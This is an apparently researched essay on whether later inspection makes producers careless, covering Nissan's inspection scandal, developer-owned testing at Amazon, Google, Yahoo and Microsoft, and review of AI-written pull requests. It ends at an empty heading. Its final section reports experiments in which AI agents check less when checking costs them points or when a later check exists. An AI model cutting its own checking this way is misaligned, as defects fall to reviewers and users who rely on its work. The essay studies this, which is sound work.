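Several inspectors at Tochigi also thought that a trainee could do the inspection as long as a certified inspector remained responsible for it. An inspector at another plant saw lending his stamp as a way of taking responsibility for a student he trusted, but this meant that the stamp no longer showed who had inspected the car.

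### Faith in the product

The investigators wrote that pride in Nissan's cars had turned into overconfidence in the skill of the people doing the inspections. They did not list faith in built-in quality among the causes, and nobody in their account argued that good assembly had made final inspection unnecessary.

The investigators found no sign that people at Nissan, from the chairman to the shop floor, took quality or safety lightly. They praised a culture in which workers solved problems for themselves, but suggested that it had also encouraged plants to manage with too few inspectors instead of asking for more. Senior quality assurance managers did not notice the shortage because they had never worked as inspectors and seldom visited the line.

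Nissan's inspectors therefore had a good deal of ownership, in that they cared about the cars and felt able to judge them. This made it easier for them to ignore a rule meant to let the government, and through it the buyer, rely on the inspection results. Workers can feel responsible for a product without seeing why an outsider might want evidence beyond their word.

The investigators did not try to show that trainees missed more defects than certified inspectors, and their account gives no reason to think that Nissan's cars became much worse. They considered the breach of trust serious regardless of the trainees' skill. Using Nissan as evidence that handing over inspection lowers quality would require knowing how many faults each group missed on comparable cars.

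In *型式指定に関する業務改善について*, a 2018 letter to Nissan's president about improving the company's inspections, Japan's transport ministry stated that 24,207 cars left Tochigi between January 2014 and October 2017 without a check of whether a lamp that lights the way into the car switched off. The check was on the official inspection sheet but not in the instructions that inspectors followed. One foreman told the lawyers he had assumed that another station was doing it, which is the kind of mistake Deming expected when companies divide responsibility.

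The staff at Tochigi had also moved three other checks to a part of the line where uncertified workers did them. The burglar alarm, for example, took about 15 seconds to sound after someone locked the car, and an inspector on the main line would have had to stand and wait. Moving the check was a sensible way to save time, and in other circumstances might have been the kind of improvement Toyota encouraged, but it meant the sheet sent to the ministry was no longer accurate.

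The Shonan plant came closest to letting production workers inspect their own area. When the certified inspector had fallen behind, workers who adjusted the wheels sometimes also measured how far the wheels turned. A machine decided whether the car passed, and one worker said he had learned the job in about a day. He and his colleagues probably measured the angle accurately, but they did it to keep the line moving, and they continued after Nissan had told the ministry that only certified inspectors were doing such checks.

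One plant, in Kyoto, had no violations. It built fewer cars, and its inspectors had more time. When it last had trainees, in 2004 and 2005, instructors stayed with them throughout, according to a manager who had been one of those instructors. This suggests that adequate time helped people follow the rule. The comparison is weak, though, because the plant had no trainees after 2005 and so could not have used them improperly after that.

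### Putting a gate around the inspectors

The ministry held Nissan's headquarters responsible as well as the plants. Headquarters knew by September 19, 2017 that trainees were inspecting cars at other plants, but it waited until September 27 to tell plant managers to answer the ministry's questions honestly. When officials visited between September 22 and 28, staff gave them inaccurate explanations and altered or deleted documents.

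The government had also missed the problem for years. The ministry acknowledged this in *適切な完成検査を確保するためのタスクフォース*, a summary of a task force's proposals for proper final inspections, and proposed unannounced audits. Nissan's own auditors had given plants at least two weeks' notice and had checked whether inspectors wore badges, but not whether the wearers were qualified.

Nissan responded by separating the inspectors more strictly. It put the inspection line behind a security gate, gave certified inspectors red caps, and barred everyone else from working there. It destroyed the spare stamps and slowed the line while it trained more people. Headquarters and an outside firm began weekly audits.

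A gate can keep trainees out, but it doesn't relieve the pressure on inspectors to keep up. Two other changes did more to address that pressure. Nissan promised to calculate how many certified inspectors each plant needed for its production rate, and to involve inspection supervisors in planning output and staffing. Supervisors who have a say in the schedule can object while it's still possible to build fewer cars.

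In September 2018, Nissan (2018) reported a second failure, this time in the fuel-economy and emissions tests it performed on samples of finished cars. Hirao and colleagues had found no uncertified staff doing emissions tests at three of the plants a year earlier, so restricting the tests to qualified staff probably did not ensure that they did them properly.

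## What happened when software developers took over testing?

From the mid-2000s, several of the largest software companies moved most of their testing to the developers who wrote the code. Giving up separate checking is less risky for software companies than for a manufacturer like Boeing, which may have to ground a fleet to correct one mistake. A company that runs a website can often replace faulty code within minutes.

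### Over the wall

Before then, developers usually handed finished work to a separate quality assurance (QA) department, which tested it before release. In *bandwagons can squeeze out good ideas*, an episode of testing consultant Brian Marick's podcast, Elisabeth Hendrickson recalls that big QA departments were the norm, partly because somebody had to run the checklists. Testers repeated the same scripted checks by hand to make sure new code had not broken anything that used to work.

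Microsoft also had testers who could program. They wrote automated tests, which run the product's code and check the results, but generally did not write the product itself. Gergely Orosz, in *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)*, reports that teams commonly had one of these testers for every two developers until about 2014. On his team at Skype, which Microsoft owned, several experienced developers thought the testers should write all the automated tests, including unit tests, which each check one small piece of code and are closely tied to how it works. The team eventually decided that developers would write the unit tests. Orosz thinks nobody would have debated this if the team had had no separate testers.

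When one developer handed over a finished feature, a tester would find a bug and send it back the next day. The developer would fix it within a few days, and the tester would find another. This was slow, but the bugs came back to the person who had made them, which did not always happen in factories with repair crews.

In *Classic Testing Mistakes*, Marick (1997) described the belief that the testing team is responsible for quality as a first major mistake. He warned of "the perverse incentives of telling developers that quality is someone else's job". He also opposed letting test managers stop a release, because the decision depends not only on bugs but also on competitors, customers and support costs, which test managers know too little about. Drug regulators take the opposite view of their inspectors, but Marick was writing about commercial software and explicitly excluded products whose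 failure could endanger people.

Someone who had worked at what Marick called a "pathologically broken organization" told him that its programmers received the acceptance test in advance. They wrote code that recognized the test cases and returned the right answers without doing the calculation. Marick thought few companies were that bad, but this is an extreme example of satisfying the inspector instead of the customer, and more testers running the same test would not have caught it.

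### The death spiral

Hendrickson argued against large test departments in her 2000 article by telling a story with invented characters. The story is a practitioner's illustration, not a study, though according to her biographical note she had seen several real examples.

Chuck, the test manager at a small software company, has a handful of largely untrained testers. His vice president, Susan, tells him to hire more. He quadruples the team, trains it and improves its methods. The developers, who had been doing a lot of testing themselves, are delighted and assume the testers will now find all the bugs. When one developer asks for more time to get her code right, her lead tells her they are already late and should just get it into test.

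More bugs therefore reach the testers, who find more in the latest release than in the previous two combined. Each serious bug delays the schedule. The testers still can't catch everything, and customers complain more than they did before Chuck expanded the team.

The higher bug count alone could reflect better testing, but better testing would not make customers complain more. Unless the release was also larger or more people were using it, the developers must have been delivering more bugs. A real company could look for the same pattern if it recorded both bug counts and customer complaints and adjusted them for the size of each release.

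Chuck then splits his testers into smaller specialized teams, some of which do kinds of testing that nobody had done before. To the developers, fewer people seem available to check their work. A development lead demands more testers, but Chuck refuses, pointing out that bad software takes longer to get through testing. The lead complains about him publicly and privately, then asks his own staff by email to test every component thoroughly before handing it over. Far fewer bugs reach the testers, schedules become more predictable, and customers get better software.

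The refusal works because the backlog delays the developers' own releases, so careless work now slows them down. Nobody has persuaded them to care more about customers. The refusal would do harm in a company whose managers skipped tests to clear the backlog. Chuck also keeps his testers. When Susan asks whether they should stop testing, he says they can't, because they would not know whether the software was good enough to ship.

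Haupt (2024), in *Tester Impact on Quality*, quotes a narrower version of the claim from the testing specialist Maaret Pyhäjärvi, who concluded that testers make quality worse "if developers let go of testing they are doing now". This risk is small at a company whose developers never tested anything.

### Amazon and Google

Amazon made its developers responsible for their software after release. Werner Vogels, its chief technology officer, described the rule in a 2006 interview as "You build it, you run it." He said this had greatly improved the quality of Amazon's services, but that was an executive's judgment, not a comparison with teams that worked differently. The rule mainly changes who answers for a defect. Developers can follow it without writing tests, though being woken when their service fails gives them a good reason to write some.

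Whittaker (2011), in *How Google Tests Software*, explained that Google needed very few dedicated testers because "developers own quality." People at Google generally assumed that a team that insisted on many testers was doing something wrong. Some engineers specialized in tools that helped developers test their own code. Others, called test engineers, tested the product from the user's point of view.

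Test engineers also checked up on the developers. Whittaker wrote that any obvious bug the test engineers found was a sign that the developers' own testing had been inadequate or sloppy, and that the test engineers raised the alarm when this happened too often. Chuck's managers treated bugs found in testing as the testers' business, whereas Google used them as evidence of how good the code was when it left the developer. Using a late check this way should make developers more careful.

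Whittaker reported, without giving figures, that easy bugs had become rare, which left him more time to look for subtle and serious ones. A reply posted in 2016 under Shamash's *From QA to Engineering Productivity*, apparently by the author, says that Google expected all engineers to write tests for their own code and "actively" avoided leaving all the tests to test engineers. That Google had to work at this suggests some developers still tried to pass the job on.

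### Yahoo's figures

Yahoo eliminated its QA team. *Yahoo's Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net* (Perry, 2015) reported that after a push between mid-2014 and early 2015, developers could no longer hand finished code to another team for checking. Their code went straight to users, and faulty code could shut down the service. Jay Rossiter, a senior vice president, said in the article that this had changed how engineers thought about problems. He and the chief architect, Amotz Maimon, said Yahoo was making fewer errors.

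The article did not define an error, and one critic joked that the count had fallen because Yahoo had fired the people doing the counting. In Perry's *Coding Without a Net at Yahoo, Part Two* (2016), Maimon said that Yahoo was releasing four to five times as many updates, while total incidents had fallen and the "relative number" of failures caused by software changes was down by about 80%. He would not release the underlying numbers. These were failures in the running service, which a company can count without testers, so the critic's objection applies less to this figure. Smaller faults that only annoyed people might not have counted as incidents.

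If "relative" means per update, the improvement is smaller than it sounds. Suppose Yahoo used to release 100 updates a month and 10 of them caused failures. After the change, it would release 400 to 500, and 2% of them, or 8 to 10, would cause failures. The number of failures would have fallen by a fifth at most.

Each update was also smaller. If developers had cut the same work into four or five pieces, and each piece was proportionately less likely to fail, the failure rate per update would have dropped by 75% to 80% without anyone taking more care. Maimon said the same number of people were getting more done, so the failure rate for a given amount of work probably fell too. The published figures don't show by how much.

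The evidence suggests that removing the testers did not cause a disaster, and the testers deserve some credit for that. By Maimon's account, Yahoo's former QA team had developed the automated testing that replaced its manual work, and some of its members became developers. Yahoo therefore kept much of the QA team's skill after abolishing the team.

The fashion retailer The Iconic moved QA to its developers in 2017. Its head of development said that a second layer of checking "just makes people lazy", according to Slashdot's *Should Developers Do All Their Own QA?*. The company also put a switch on every new feature so that developers could turn it off if it went wrong, which limits the damage from mistakes even if developers don't become more careful.

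### Microsoft's online services

In July 2014, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that with new ways of building cloud software, it often made sense for developers, rather than a separate team, to test and fix bugs (HeraldNet, *CEO outlines new vision for Microsoft*). Microsoft retired its specialized testing role that year and cut many of the jobs. Business Insider reported that the remaining dedicated testers would focus on whole products and cloud services instead of individual features.

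Some teams had already made the change quietly. In 2014, Orosz joined a Skype web team that had six developers and three testers on paper but treated all nine as developers. The team released a new version every day, so waiting a day or two for a tester made no sense. Orosz says the team became much more productive and stopped arguing about whether to fix the bugs that testers found.

Brian Harry, a Microsoft vice president, described a larger conversion in *How we approach testing VSTS to enable continuous delivery* (2017). His group made an online service for software teams, and its testers had written tens of thousands of automated tests over eight years. Many of these tests worked through the product's screens, so a cosmetic change could break them. A full run took most of a day. Harry's list of the drawbacks of separate testing included a "lack of accountability on the developers" and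 their lack of motivation to write code that was easy to test.

The group merged developers with testers and replaced nearly all the old tests with smaller, faster ones. By 2017 it had about 45,300 tests and ran them roughly 450 times a day. It ran the fastest kinds on every pull request, so a developer could find out about a mistake while she still remembered the code. A worker at NUMMI could hear about a mistake from the next station in much the same way.

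The work took more than two years, and in some three-week periods it was most of what a team did. Harry wrote that he would hate to calculate the total cost. He said the group was starting to see better quality, but he published no defect figures. Because the tests, the speed of feedback and the developers' duties all changed together, it's hard to tell how much of any improvement came from developers feeling more accountable.

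### Windows

Microsoft also made its Windows developers responsible for basic functional testing. An employee quoted by Redmond Channel Partner (2018) described this as a focus on "quality upstream", with engineers testing earlier and more often. Complaints soon followed. Business Insider's *One of Satya Nadella's key changes at Microsoft could be backfiring* reported that products felt unfinished and that the first big update to Windows 10 was full of bugs. The article mainly criticized Microsoft for making the change too fast.

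In October 2018, Microsoft paused the release of a major Windows 10 update for the first time, to investigate what it called "a small but serious issue". The Register's *Memo to Microsoft* (2018) traced Windows 10's problems to the decision to discard testers.

Microsoft's *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) defended the new approach by reporting that customer service calls and chats had fallen steadily for three years while the number of computers running Windows 10 grew. Microsoft and its critics could both be right, since the average release can improve while an occasional one goes badly wrong. Microsoft's figures began after the 2014 cuts, so they don't compare the new system with the old one.

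Windows developers had a harder testing job than Yahoo's. More than 700 million devices ran Windows 10, with 16 million combinations of hardware and drivers (the software that operates each piece of hardware). No developer could test more than a tiny fraction of these combinations. Microsoft relied on outside laboratories, volunteers who installed early versions, and data from customers' machines. It also released updates gradually so it could stop if problems appeared.

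Microsoft had therefore moved some checking to developers and some to customers. Marick had warned in 1997 against relying too much on volunteers who try early versions. He thought they tolerated bugs better than most buyers and often did not report them. Few users may report even a serious problem, so by November 2018 Microsoft had added a way for them to indicate its severity.

Windows still had a poor reputation in 2026. Allan (2026), in *We've had 3 months of Microsoft fixing Windows 11 now*, reviewed Microsoft's campaign to fix the current version. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft’s week of quiet power moves*, reported that by October the company was promising a "low-disruption" update after a year of bugs and emergency patches. These bugs are weak evidence about who should do the testing, because so much else changed in the twelve years after the cuts.

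### Surveys and recordings

The best-known research on who should own tests comes from DORA, a program that surveys people who work in software about their teams' practices and performance. DORA's *test automation* reports that teams perform better when developers are primarily responsible for creating and maintaining automated tests and can easily fix failures. It did not find this benefit when a QA department was responsible for the tests.

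DORA gives two reasons for its finding. When developers change the code, they often break tests that stay broken until another group repairs them. Developers who don't write tests also tend to write code that is hard to test. Even conscientious developers could cause both problems, so the finding would show that dividing the work creates problems of its own, not that separate testers make people careless.

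DORA states that developer ownership "drives" better performance, but a survey of this kind can show only a correlation. For example, well-organized code may make it easier for teams both to write tests and to release safely. The respondents also describe their own teams. Performance here means how quickly and reliably a team delivers software, whereas the argument about testers concerns the first-pass defect rate.

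Developers' own accounts of testing can also be badly wrong. Beller and colleagues monitored 416 developers for about five months, according to a summary in *How Developers Engineer Test Cases* (2021). The developers estimated that they spent half their time on testing, but they spent a quarter. Most did not really test the code they wrote, and they rarely ran tests in their editors. DORA's question about who maintains the tests is probably easier to answer accurately than one about time, but the study is a good reason to be wary of self-reports.

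The low figures don't show that developers were leaving the work to testers, because many of the projects had no automated tests to run and some developers may have tested outside their editors. The study describes people who wrote their tests by hand. Now that AI agents can write tests, the time a developer spends on testing is a weaker measure of how well she has checked her work.

### Duty without time or skill

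Developers who value testing may still not do it. *Testability First!* (2019) describes a software project whose developers said tests were important but wrote none because they were under pressure to add features and the requirements changed often. They tended to give up when a component was hard to test. None of them seemed to know that some bugs kept coming back, and they all said they would have written a test if they had known.

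*A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing* (2023) found similar obstacles. About 35% of respondents faced significant difficulties because testing their project took so much effort, and many prioritized other tasks. About 60% were confident that their project was tested well enough.

Alberto Savoia and Bob Evans invented a score for finding the code that developers are likely to have left untested. Savoia (2011), in *This Code is CRAP*, defines it as

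complexity² × (1 − coverage)³ + complexity,

where complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, and coverage is the share of them that automated tests exercise. Code with ten paths scores 110 if it has no tests and 10 if the tests cover everything. Savoia and Evans considered anything above 30 bad. They took tests as a sign that developers "cared enough, knew enough and had enough time" to write them. Abolishing a test department may make developers care more, but it does not teach them to test or give them time to do it.

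Google had to build up its developers' testing skills. According to DORA, unit testing was not widespread in the company's early years, and a group of volunteers called the Testing Grouplet helped spread it by teaching colleagues and persuading them that it was worthwhile.

### What the author overlooks

Even with time and training, developers can miss some kinds of problems. Marick thought programmers could do a perfectly good job of finding places where their code did not do what they intended, but were poor at noticing special cases they had overlooked, problems in how their code worked with other people's, and features that users would find confusing. A developer who never thought of a case while writing the code is unlikely to think of it while writing the tests, however careful she is. When Orosz worked alongside former testers at Skype, they pointed out unusual cases he had not considered.

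Marick later provided an example himself. He had written a program to track his working hours, testing it as he went, and let Hendrickson try it at a workshop. Within about five minutes, she got it to record the same time for two different tasks, and his first reaction was that she must have cheated.

In the podcast episode, Hendrickson says overconfidence is one drawback of having developers do the testing, though she considers it easier to fix than a failure to test at all. One of the best projects she worked on had no QA staff, but she was on the team and knew how to look for trouble. Other teams without testers had no one with that skill, and some shipped bugs that prevented customers from paying. She also thinks developers' tests made specialist testers more useful. Once automated tests caught the simple mistakes, testers could stop working through scripts and explore the product for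 problems nobody had predicted.

Chris McMahon, another guest on the episode, thinks a project needs a separate test function when it is both highly complex and highly risky. It can do without one if bugs don't matter much, as in a browser game where players could walk through walls, or if its staff are very good at undoing changes. Quickly undoing a change limits the damage from a bug that escapes, which weakens the case for inspection under Deming's rule.

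McMahon had seen this approach work at Wikipedia, which hired him to set up its testing after 11 years without a test environment. Developers reviewed each other's code, and skilled administrators watched the site closely and reversed any change that caused trouble. He and a colleague then built a test environment, and it soon revealed a bug. Everyone saw it, but they assumed the new environment was at fault and released the code. The bug corrupted the headers of hundreds of articles. Reversing the code could not restore the text, and the repairs took weeks.

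## Do people who submit AI-written work leave the checking to reviewers?

When Yahoo and Microsoft made developers test their own code, the developers had written that code themselves, but a developer who works with an AI agent may be submitting code she didn't write. She describes the change she wants, the agent edits the files and perhaps runs some tests, and she submits the result as a pull request. The reviewer is a colleague or, in an open-source project, a maintainer, who is often a volunteer. The reviewer treats her as the producer because the pull request is hers, but she is also the first person who can check what the agent did.

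Some submitters apparently skip that check. In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) complained about junior engineers who give their coworkers "giant, untested PRs" and expect code review to handle the rest. He called this a dereliction of duty. He thinks developers should see the code work themselves and include an automated test before asking for a review. In *Anti-patterns*, a chapter of his guide to working with agents, he added that the reviewers could have prompted an agent themselves, so it is unclear what such a submitter contributes.

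Critics of inspection departments similarly complained that operators left the checking to inspectors. But an operator who stops measuring her pins still has to make them, while someone who submits an agent's code without looking at it may have only written a request.

### Whose code is it?

People feel that AI-written code is less their own. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) report an experiment in which 59 computer science students did three short programming tasks, some with ChatGPT and others with only an ordinary web search. Among the 55 students included in the analysis, those with ChatGPT considered 44.6% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 80.8% for the other group.

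That gap may partly reflect honest reporting, since ChatGPT had written some of the code. The students with ChatGPT also scored higher on automated tests of their code, at 89% compared with 69% for the others. But they remembered less about what they had submitted, recalling 41% of the material immediately afterward compared with 53%. A reviewer would therefore have received better code from them, but less useful answers to questions about it.

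In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) had developers work with three AI assistants: one offered minimal help, one made substantial suggestions and one wrote the complete code. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) reports that the study had 30 participants. The more the assistant did, the less the developers felt that the code belonged to them. They also felt less responsible for it when the assistant gave more than minimal help, though they still felt some responsibility with all three. They became less comfortable telling technical reviewers that the code was theirs, but their willingness to accept accountability for software in live use stayed about the same.

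So these developers were still prepared to answer for code that they felt was less their own. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) found a similar pattern in the writings of four early adopters from 2025 and a survey in 2026. Agents had become much more involved in the work, but people remained accountable for it.

However, accepting accountability in a questionnaire requires nothing of a developer, who can sincerely accept it without reading the code. Camargo also asks whether people would claim code that failed in the same way as code that succeeded, and notes that answering this would take evidence of how they behave after a failure.

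### How much submitters read

Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, come closer to measuring what submitters check. They surveyed 33 of 36 students who had worked in pairs, with one week to build an application using agents. The median student read 30% of the generated code before adding it to the project, and 45% read 20% or less. Most said they could not explain the code to a colleague. Even so, 17 of the 33 felt responsible for its defects, including six who could not have modified it without the agent.

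Students who read more of the code felt more ownership of it, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Reading may make people feel that code is theirs, or people who feel that way may read more. Skill could also explain both the reading and the ownership, since ownership was more strongly correlated with students' confidence in their own programming (0.57).

The students' reasons for not reading the code had little to do with anyone checking it later. Several blamed the deadline and the assignment's 100,000-line minimum. Others accepted whatever seemed to work. Only 36% thought they could judge whether generated code was correct, so many would have gained little from reading more of it.

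The assignment's check did affect what some students produced. Only three teams reached 100,000 lines, and all three did it with generated code that their applications never used. Like the programmers in Marick's "pathologically broken organization", they knew exactly what the checker would measure. One team submitted 137,733 lines, of which 742 made up the application.

People also skip reading the code when they have no obvious reviewer to rely on. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classifies scientists' descriptions of how they checked AI-written programs. About 53% described running the code, 19% described reading it, and only 2% mentioned asking a colleague or someone else with relevant expertise. Some probably read the code without saying so, but few of the scientists seem to have counted on a second person, and many apparently settled for seeing the program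 run.

The volume of generated code is another reason. Of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 56% said they inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate.

By May 2026, even Willison no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, including code for production use, as he admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (Willison, 2026). He said he had stopped because the agents had become more reliable, and didn't mention relying on a reviewer to check the code instead. He compared it to using a service built by another team without reading that team's code. He felt guilty about it and worried that he would eventually trust an agent at the wrong moment.

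His habit doesn't necessarily mean that worse code reaches the next person. If a share a of an agent's changes are defective, and the submitter catches and fixes a share s of those, the first-pass defect rate is a(1 − s). If the agent gets 10% of changes wrong and the submitter catches half of them, 5% of the changes she submits are defective. If a better agent gets only 5% wrong and she stops checking, the rate is still 5%. But if she also submits three times as many changes, the reviewer receives three times as many defective ones and has no more time than before.

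### What the public record shows

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Shyam Agarwal and colleagues analyzed pull requests on GitHub, a website where many software projects keep their code. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the work. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

These figures describe a different problem from the one Willison raised. He objected to submitters who don't look at the code and leave reviewers to do all the work, but in the 40.1%, only the submitter looked at it. GitHub also doesn't record what developers read on their own computers before opening a pull request, so it can't show how many submitters checked their agents' work first.

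In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the steady rate for human-written ones. If expecting a review makes people careless, submitters should have become less careful over those months. Testing this would require the first-pass defect rate, which the analysis doesn't include. The agents also became considerably more reliable in November 2025, according to Ververs and colleagues, so code could have improved even if submitters were checking less of it.

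Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their results can reverse under other reasonable definitions. Their main example is whether a developer who invokes an agent counts as an independent reviewer of its work or as an author reviewing her own. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone other than the author reviews 70 of 100 human-written pull requests. Of 100 agent-written ones, a colleague reviews 50, only the developer who invoked the agent reviews 40, and nobody reviews 10. The agent-written pull requests are reviewed more often than the human-written ones (90 against 70) if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often (50 against 70) if she doesn't.

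| How the developer who invoked the agent counts | Agent-written, independently reviewed | Human-written, independently reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| As an independent reviewer | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| As the author | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The first definition suits someone who wants to know whether any human saw the code. The second is better for finding out whether submitters rely on reviewers, because it distinguishes between the two groups.

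The direction of the trend is also in dispute. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, which suggests oversight was weakening. Both results could be correct if a larger share of pull requests gets some human review but each review is more superficial.

These conflicts led Agarwal and colleagues to build a theory of what might be causing the trends. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review and used language models to label the claims in a sample of 3,100. They then used these labels to build, largely by hand, a causal model with 26 factors and 67 relationships. Its central claim is that whether AI makes software better or worse depends on the team members' expertise and how the team organizes review. If so, submitters could be careful in one company and careless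 in another. But the model is based on what practitioners believe, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as propositions for others to test.

### What reviewers report

Reviewers are sure that some submitters skip the checking. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analyzed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Slop is a derogatory term for low-quality AI-generated content. Some reviewers felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". One asked the submitters whether they knew what their code did and refused to approve it when they didn't. Another described a team of six reviewers who received 30 pull requests a day.

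Baltes and colleagues found these posts by searching for the phrase "AI slop", so nearly everyone in the sample was probably discussing a problem. The posts illustrate the complaint, but they can't be used to estimate how often submitters behave this way. The most common topic, in 256 posts, was the incentives and corporate pressures behind slop, such as payments for bug reports and public counts of each developer's contributions. A person chasing those rewards might submit unread code even if she didn't expect a reviewer to catch the mistakes. Many developers in the same discussions endorsed the rule "It's not AI's code, it's my code".

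*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Of the respondents, 60.7% said low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers were a problem, but only 25.9% called them a major one. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Newcomers to a project may never deal with its reviewers again, so they have less reason to be careful than colleagues who will work with the same reviewers again.

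Reviewers say they have become stricter in response, which could discourage submitters from leaving the checking to them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second report on the survey, covers what reviewers would do if they could not verify part of a change in time. While 19.4% said they would block a human-written change until someone resolved the question, 43.9% would block an AI-written one. The share who treated unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review rose from 14.6% for human-written changes to 29.3% for AI-written ones. About half said that missing tests would make them postpone or skip an AI-written pull request that changed how the software behaved. With such reviewers, careless submitters delay their own work, as Hendrickson's developers did once Chuck refused to hire more testers.

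Other changes in reviewing could have the opposite effect. When asked what usually convinced them that they had verified a change enough to approve it, 55.2% of respondents chose reasoning through the critical cases themselves for AI-written changes, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. The share who sometimes rewrote part of the code to verify complicated logic was also higher for AI-written changes, at 20.5% compared with 11.1%. A submitter who expects this much checking from her reviewer has less to gain by doing it first, as Ye's model predicts.

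The survey recorded what reviewers said they generally did, and reviewers could judge submitters' care only from the code, the tests and the answers to their questions. A submitter who had checked an agent's work for an hour and missed a bug might look much like one who had never opened the file.

### Not writing the code, or expecting a review

Almost every AI-written pull request has two possible causes of carelessness. The submitter did not write the code, so she may know it less well and care about it less. She also knows that someone will review it, so she may leave the checking to the reviewer. A reviewer who receives an untested change can't tell which cause was responsible, and the remedies differ. Having the submitter explain the code might help if the cause is that she didn't write it. If she is relying on the review, the remedy depends more on how reviewers handle her mistakes.

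A third cause is trust in the agent. In the double-checking experiments, people eased off mostly when they followed a reliable first checker, not when they expected a later check. Submitters check after the agent and before the reviewer, so if they behave similarly, they are more likely to relax because the agent is good than because a reviewer will check the work. Willison's account of his own habits fits this.

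Several experiments isolate the effect of AI help. Bergh and Vassar assigned students to work with or without ChatGPT. In *Delegated Minds* (2026), 138 people did a writing task by hand or with an AI assistant, and those with the assistant felt less control over the work and less personal investment in it. Both studies suggest that people feel less ownership of work they did not produce themselves, but neither varied whether participants expected a review.

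The related experiments that Rahman and colleagues compare in *Plausible Is Not Enough* don't answer this question either. Perry and colleagues gave some of their 47 participants an AI assistant for security-related programming. Those participants wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure, so they may have checked too little simply because they saw no need. Singh and colleagues tested how people judge someone else's work, not how carefully they prepare their own. They told 385 developers that a proposed change came from either a human or an AI, and found no clear effect on whether the developers accepted it.

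The closest evidence on how expecting a review affects developers comes from interviews and simulated reviews by Alami and colleagues, who found that peer review can turn individual responsibility into collective accountability. A developer might take more care because she doesn't want to let her colleagues down, or less because they share the blame. None of these studies shows which effect is larger among people who submit AI-written code.

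### An experiment that would separate them

An experimenter could give every participant the same agent-written code, with ten known defects hidden in it, and ask them to get it ready to submit. She would then randomly assign each participant to one of three groups.

| Group | What participants expect after they submit | What happens to defects found later |
|---|---|---|
| No review | The code goes straight into use | Nobody looks for them |
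| Review with repair | A skilled reviewer examines it | The reviewer fixes them |
| Review with return | The same reviewer examines it | The participant has to fix them, unpaid |

The experimenter would give all three groups the same deadline and tell them they were equally responsible for defects that reached users. A second paid task would give participants a reason to check less, as other work does in a real job. The main result would be the number of hidden defects still in the code at submission. The experimenter would also record how much of the code participants opened and which tests they ran.

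Since nobody in the three groups wrote the code, any difference between them would come from what they expected to happen next. If the critics are right, participants should leave the most defects when a reviewer will quietly repair them. Having to fix the defects they missed might remove that effect, or even make people more careful than they are with no review.

The experimenter could measure the effect of not having written the code by repeating the three conditions with other participants, working on programs they had written themselves a week earlier. She would hide ten similar defects in each program. Repeating the experiment with agents of different known reliability would show how much the results depend on trust.

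The experiment could be fairly small. Suppose participants who expect no review leave an average of three of the ten defects, with a standard deviation of two. With about 63 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from three to four as statistically significant. Fewer than ten people per group would be enough to detect a rise from three to six, which is the break-even point for a reviewer who catches half of the defects, because three would remain after review.

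To study habits that develop over months, a company could randomly decide which low-risk changes a colleague will review, and tell developers the decision before they start each change. Auditors would later count the defects in the reviewed and unreviewed changes, using the versions the developers first submitted. The audit should have no consequences for the developers, who might otherwise treat it as another review.

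## Do AI agents take less care when their work will be checked?

A company can tell a coding agent, in the instructions for each task, that a person will review its code before anyone uses it. If the agent then tests its work less, the developer who submits the code and the colleague who reviews it have more mistakes to catch. For an agent, care means observable actions, such as reading the relevant files, running tests and fixing what fails.

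### What might carry over from workers

Several causes of careless factory work don't apply to agents. An agent earns no piece rate, doesn't tire toward the end of a shift, and has no grudge against a foreman.

Points can take the place of wages, though. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which an agent loses points by checking, and the check mainly helps another agent. In one version, the agent could either answer an easy question of its own for 0.35 points or skip it and spend points to look up a danger hidden from its partner. The lookup guaranteed the team a one-point prize, of which the agent received a stated share. When the lookup fee was 0.10 points, the agent gave up 0.45 points in total, so it gained only if its share was above 45%.

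OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never looked when it stood to lose 0.05 points by looking, and always looked when it stood to gain 0.05. It behaved like the analyst in Ye's model. Anthropic's Fable 5 looked in 97.9% of the decisions where it stood to lose. But when its partner was another agent instead of a script, its lookup rate fell from 56% with no fee to 6% with a fee of 0.15. Coding tasks rarely attach a fee to running a test, so the game is evidence only that some agents check less when their instructions give them a reason to.

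Agents might also learn carelessness from their training text, which includes many accounts of people leaving a job to someone else. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested whether AI agents reproduce classic findings from psychology, with very uneven results. Some effects appeared only when the prompt named the original experiment, and one never appeared. A single sentence about the agent's persona could remove or reverse an effect. Social loafing in humans is therefore a poor basis for predicting how agents will behave, though it is a good reason to test them.

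### "Not the only safeguard"

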